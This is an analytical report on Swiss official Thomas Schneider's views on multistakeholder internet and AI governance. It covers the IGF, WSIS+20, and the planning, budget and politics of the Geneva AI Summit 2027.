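It is also hard to reconcile with what Schneider has said since. According to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG outcomes shared at IGF 2025 session in Norway* (2025), he warned against diplomats shaping the WSIS+20 review behind closed doors. Asked at the same session how internet policy can work when many governments lack technical knowledge, he replied that civil society, business and academia must step in where public institutions fall short. By that reasoning, the drafting group needed outsiders too. More openness might have meant fewer signatures, but in that case inclusion and wide membership conflict, and Schneider does not say in his general remarks about inclusion which should take priority.

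### Keeping the forums that exist

Schneider wants to keep the forums that already work, as well as open forums up. In his Delhi speech he treated the existing AI forums as a base to build on, and he made a similar argument during WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The IGF's future was at stake in that review because the UN had only ever renewed its mandate for a limited period.

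Schneider is president of the association that supports EuroDIG, the yearly European dialogue on internet governance. In that role he presented its contribution to the review in June 2025, which called for a permanent IGF. He also moderated a session with the Kenyan and Albanian ambassadors leading the review, recorded in Digital Watch's *High Level Session 5 Charting the Path Forward for the WSis+20 Review*. Participants wanted to avoid duplication between WSIS and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Norway's digital minister, Karianne Tung, thought WSIS should take the lead and that its broad goals could cover new technologies without being rewritten.

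In December 2025, the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent, as Schneider and EuroDIG had asked. But it had not followed the wider principle of using existing forums. Four months earlier, it had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for much the same mix of participants. Unlike the IGF, the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. If governments let it lapse after 2027, the IGF would be an obvious place to continue the discussion.

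A permanent forum can still be ineffective. At the IGF's opening in Norway, Lesotho's technology minister, Nthati Moorosi, said that there had been "too many dialogues" and that it was time to act, because the digital divide was still wide. She said Lesotho had already explained its needs to powerful countries and companies at several forums. Earlier in the same session, though, she had called the IGF one of the few places where a small state can raise its problems with global actors. As an example of such a problem, she cited social media platforms that kept showing campaign content during Lesotho's pre-election blackout.

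Norway's state secretary Marianne Wilhelmsen had defended the IGF against this kind of criticism a month before. In EuroDIG's *Wrap up 2025* (2025), she says that its lack of decision-making power is part of its strength, because it allows continuous and open discussion. She has a point, since governments would speak more guardedly if the IGF could bind them, but this doesn't help Lesotho with election rules. Schneider's view seems to fall between those of the two women. At the opening he described the IGF as "decision shaping", and said that in his experience results are better when people can also take part in the decision.

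### Changing how rules are made

Schneider offered his most radical ideas about participation at the Kyoto session in 2023, where the panel discussed how international bodies should handle AI and whatever follows it. He said that rule-makers are going the wrong way if they simply try to work faster. Human brains may not be able to keep up with the details, he argued, so people should concentrate on broad developments and perhaps use algorithms to help develop regulation. "Don't ask me how," he added, since he is not a technician.

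Schneider said that some Swiss members of parliament were already using ChatGPT to write questions to the government, and that officials were waiting for permission to use it for the answers. He half-joked that the two machines could then write to each other while the politicians and civil servants went on holiday. A parliamentary question is supposed to make a minister explain something. If nobody on either side reads the text, the procedure is faster but nobody is accountable. Regulators who used a commercial model to write AI rules would also depend on a company that those rules are meant to govern.

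Other speakers on the panel thought that ordinary methods could still work. Gallia Daor of the OECD said that the organisation developed its AI principles in about a year, faster than any other recommendation it had developed, even with many outside experts involved. Sheetal Kumar argued that preparing for the future "doesn't have to be high-tech" and that institutions could start by sharing clear information in time and inviting a wider range of people, which many still fail to do.

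Schneider also wants to change who makes the rules. He complained that people are trying to solve 21st-century problems with "the institutional arrangements that we've made in the 19th century", a point he credited to the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter and others. Parliaments and the separation of powers arrived in many countries at about the same time as industry, and he expects digital technology to change institutions again. He suggested that as technology becomes less tied to physical places, rule-making might too.

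Schneider asked why people should have a say only where they hold citizenship, which may be an accident of birth, and not where they live. He imagined dividing power among stakeholders, voluntary groups or the people involved in a particular situation, and thought this could represent people better than "classical 19th century parliaments". He said societies "may have to develop" such a system, but he did not propose a design.

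Letting foreign residents vote where they live would be a modest reform, and some places already allow it in local elections. Giving power to stakeholder groups is much harder. Parliamentary elections have a list of voters and a rule for counting their votes, but somebody would have to decide which groups count as stakeholders in AI, how much weight each one gets, and who speaks for people who belong to none. At ICANN, the governments argued for months about one limit on one committee's vote. Voters can also remove a member of parliament, whereas Pisanty warned after the ICANN transition that the groups that now held the power had yet to accept rules as strict as those the community had imposed on the board.

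## What role does he see for Geneva and Switzerland?

Schneider wants Switzerland to be a good host. In his written Delhi statement, from the day after Switzerland secured the next AI summit, he says the Swiss will "only be the facilitators". He told SATW that a small country cannot impose its ideas on others and has to reach its goals together with them.

### What a small country can do

In Delhi, he said the Swiss would first look for areas where countries share a vision and want to make progress, and then work with them on practical steps. Before the summit they would also look for gaps in global and regional AI governance. He had no focus for the summit yet and invited suggestions. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the speech as delivered, he added that Switzerland's motive was "not to make a show".

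In the SATW interview he said Switzerland would concentrate on topics that could reach the broadest possible consensus. He thinks the country's reputation helps, because others know it treats everyone fairly and runs inclusive processes, which make the results more legitimate.

Schneider relies on the Diplo Foundation and the Geneva Internet Platform to help communities with fewer resources find their way among the existing forums. Diplo trains diplomats and runs the Platform, which publishes Digital Watch. A ministry with two people working on digital policy could use their guides to decide which of a dozen meetings to attend, though it would still have to pay for the travel.

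Jovan Kurbalija, who heads both organisations, has raised this problem himself. In a Geneva Press Club debate, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Experts Debate Switzerland's Future as a Digital Governance Leader* (2024), he said that NGOs from countries such as Indonesia, India, South Africa and Brazil come for a meeting and then leave, so they have no influence on day-to-day decisions. Francesca Bosco of the CyberPeace Institute, which helps NGOs defend themselves against cyberattacks, thought there were already plenty of consultations and wanted civil society to help design initiatives from the start.

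### The plans for June 2027

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre, according to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, settled the outline in August. Its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government hopes for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that outlast the summit, but does not mention a treaty.

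Schneider is helping to organise the summit but is not in charge of it. His department, known as UVEK in German, leads the preparations. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, coordinates them as the government's delegate. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can discuss the summit's topics beforehand at a series of events called "Road to Geneva".

The government expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million. In internal papers from 2025, included in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), Schneider's department and the foreign ministry estimated that Britain had spent about CHF 43 million on its summit and France about CHF 11 million. To keep the cost down, they proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of state and government, which would save several million francs, largely on security. They also wanted to hold the summit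 alongside the ITU's AI for Good Summit, when many of the right people would already be in Geneva.

Inviting ministers also limits what the summit can do. Ministers can agree on a shared definition or a testing programme, but a larger bargain between the United States and China would probably need their presidents. UVEK and EDA also expected a meeting of leaders to attract more attention, although they thought this mattered less in Switzerland, which has no powerful president.

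The draft budget of December 2025 set aside little money for bringing people to Geneva. It has CHF 30,000 for the expenses of important outside participants such as speakers, and CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks. The total has grown since, and other donors may pay for delegates from poorer countries. If they do not, many of the people Schneider wants to include will have to follow the summit online.

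In January, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that outside contributions to the summit would supplement existing budgets. The draft terms would give sponsors who contribute at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. The government promised in August that sponsors would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. If the draft terms still apply, large companies can pay for a place on a panel that few NGOs could afford, although this would not give them control of the agenda.

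### What the minister wants

Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, is Schneider's superior and has spoken for Switzerland at the most important meetings, including the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Rösti said there that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. His remarks seem consistent with Schneider's views, although no statement by Schneider at the Dialogue has been found.

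In 2027 the Swiss hosts will again face the split seen in the Dialogue's written submissions, between governments that wanted capacity-building and other groups that mostly wanted safety. The summit's two priorities are easy to accept because they offer something to both sides, but they do not settle which side gets more of the two days.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that on 8 July Rösti described international governance of AI as positive if it was "minimal". Schneider made clear in his Delhi speech that he expects many more norms on top of the Convention. One can hold both views if a few international rules set the minimum, as the Convention does, and national authorities and standards bodies write the detailed norms for each sector. But somebody has to negotiate these norms and make them compatible, and a government that wants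 as little international governance as possible has less reason to pay for that work.

The two men also rank the summit's purposes differently. Schneider, speaking to SATW, began with international AI governance and Geneva's role in it, then turned to Switzerland as a place for research and business. Rösti told a forum of the industry initiative Digitalswitzerland in September that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) adds that he thought many of the open questions about AI regulation were ones no country could answer alone.

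Some of this difference probably comes from the audience. In his speech at the *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, Rösti (2026) said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another", which is close to what Schneider tells sceptical companies. But Schneider is an official, and where they disagree, Rösti, as the minister, has more say over what Switzerland proposes in June.

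### The Swiss middle way

Switzerland also wants to use the summit to present its own approach to AI regulation. Schneider told SATW that the government will change the law sector by sector where possible and limit general rules to central areas that affect fundamental rights. For example, software that helps doctors read scans could come under the rules for medical devices, while a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI could apply in every field. The EU instead covers all sectors in one law, the AI Act. Schneider calls the Swiss approach a middle way and relies on the Convention to make it interoperable with other systems.

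Many Swiss companies see regulation as a brake. Schneider answers that investors need stable conditions, and that consumers have to trust that somebody will limit the damage. He wants the simplest and least bureaucratic rules that achieve this.

The people who enforce sector rules know the field, which is an advantage. But for general-purpose models, sector rules have the same weakness as Schneider's rule about regulating uses, because each regulator would see one use and nobody would be responsible for the model itself. OFCOM is coordinating codes of conduct and other non-binding measures with the private sector. These could fill part of the gap, but only for companies that choose to follow them.

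The Federal Office of Justice is working out the binding rules for the draft law, which is due to go out for consultation by the end of 2026. Cantons, parties and interest groups will then comment on the draft before the government sends a bill to parliament, so even if the draft is on time, it is very unlikely to be law by June 2027. Switzerland will probably not have ratified the Convention by then either, so Schneider will be recommending a treaty that his own country has signed but not yet joined.

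### Is Geneva losing its lead?

The Press Club debate of July 2024 was about whether Switzerland was losing its status as a leader in digital governance. Grégoire Barbey, a journalist at *Le Temps*, had found that Geneva's NGOs were worried about money because donors were becoming rarer and more demanding. The Internet Society had decided to close its Geneva office and spend the money on its mission instead. Schneider replied that ICANN's new chief executive would be based in Geneva, and doubted that living near the UN in New York or the OECD in Paris was much cheaper.

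He was more concerned about the gap between what the Swiss expect and what they pay for. Parliament, the media and the public want Switzerland to be influential, he said, but officials lack the staff. For the first WSIS meeting in 2003, the government initially asked parliament for 10 million francs and later for more than 20 million, which a small country cannot do every year. Dutch cities, New York and the Gulf states were competing for the same role, some with far more money.

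Schneider thought Geneva could still compete because so many organisations are already there, which makes each new project cheaper. The 2027 summit, for example, uses existing conference facilities and is meant to share an audience with AI for Good. His argument also depends on the organisations working together. Kurbalija's team had examined about 120 million links on the websites of Geneva's international institutions and found that only 0.48% led to another Geneva institution. This is weak evidence about how often people cooperate, because websites mostly link to their own pages. But Schneider agreed that the organisations should make more use of each other's work.

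He also called Switzerland one of the most influential countries in digital policy, and said that much of this influence is invisible. He finds it more effective to "fight for ideas and leave the glory sometimes to others". He may be right about Switzerland's influence, but outsiders can hardly check it. Working this way also makes his funding problem worse, because quiet successes are hard to explain to voters. He urged people in Geneva to explain the city's value to German-speaking Switzerland, where most voters live.

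Schneider doubted in 2024 that New York could get things done, but a year later UVEK and EDA warned that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of digital policy to New York, including AI governance, and that US policy was shrinking international centres such as Geneva. The Swiss government has responded with CHF 269 million to strengthen Geneva's international role, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

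Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue, but New York will host the second in May 2027, a month before the AI summit in Geneva. Swissinfo reports that the summit series moves to the United Arab Emirates in 2028. A project that begins in Geneva in June will therefore need an organisation to look after it afterwards. The ITU and the other bodies based in Geneva could do this if their members agree.

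### Can Switzerland mediate between the great powers?

SATW asked Schneider how far Switzerland could be a neutral mediator between the United States, the EU and China. He answered that he plans to look for the broadest possible consensus. That approach suits a host, who can choose topics on which people nearly agree, but a mediator has to deal with the topics that divide them. One of these is American export controls on advanced chips, which UVEK and EDA name among the measures that threaten to deepen polarisation. They also recall that US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit his government would do everything to defend American leadership in AI, and a government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to want a mediator.

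In 2023, Schneider said that nobody can blame the UN or the ITU when their members refuse to cooperate. He made a similar point at the Press Club, distinguishing what the ITU wants from "what the member states let an institution do". By the same reasoning, Switzerland could run an excellent summit and still make no progress between Washington and Beijing. The remark is fair, but it could excuse almost any result. A host still influences the agenda, the guest list, the draft texts and the follow-up, and people can reasonably judge the Swiss on those.

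The United States and the EU have both signed the Convention, so they at least have a common text to work from. China has not signed it. China is gathering partners in the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States is doing the same in Pax Silica. The most realistic subject for talks between China and the United States is probably something both need despite their rivalry, such as a way to warn each other about a serious AI accident. They could agree on that without agreeing about human rights or who should lead in AI.

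Many Swiss politicians want the summit to be more ambitious. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members of all groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the council, wrote in November that Geneva must produce more than a group photo. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, and for standards and independent tests, because developers still largely check their own models. In April, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) had already reported frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation.

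Andrey wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel has done for large banks for over fifty years. The comparison supports Schneider's caution as well as Andrey's ambition. The Basel Committee meets in Switzerland, but it exists because large countries wanted it. Central banks from the leading economies created it after a series of bank failures in 1974. Its standards are not legally binding, but its members apply them because a failure in one country can hurt the others.

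He also suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent testing centre for AI, with internationally recognised findings. This proposal depends less on the great powers, since Switzerland could start without a treaty, although developers would have to give the institute access to their models. If Americans and Chinese both trusted its results, they would have some shared facts to negotiate about.

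Andrey says that after some hesitation the government now supports the cross-party motion, which demands this ambition and the money for it. But it opposes a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura, who wants to use the summit to start a process towards a binding treaty on serious risks from especially capable AI. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the government shares part of her concern. A treaty process that the United States or China refused to join would embarrass the host. But if Switzerland waits for a broad consensus before proposing such a process, the summit may never discuss it.

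Britain may broker an international agreement on AI before Switzerland does. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but not Switzerland, and its summits bring together heads of state and government.

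The two plans could compete for attention from the same ministers and the press. They could also help each other. Geneva can invite the many developing countries that have no seat in the G20, and its working groups could prepare definitions or testing methods for the British compact. Such cooperation would follow Schneider's rule of building on what exists and his advice to let others take the credit.
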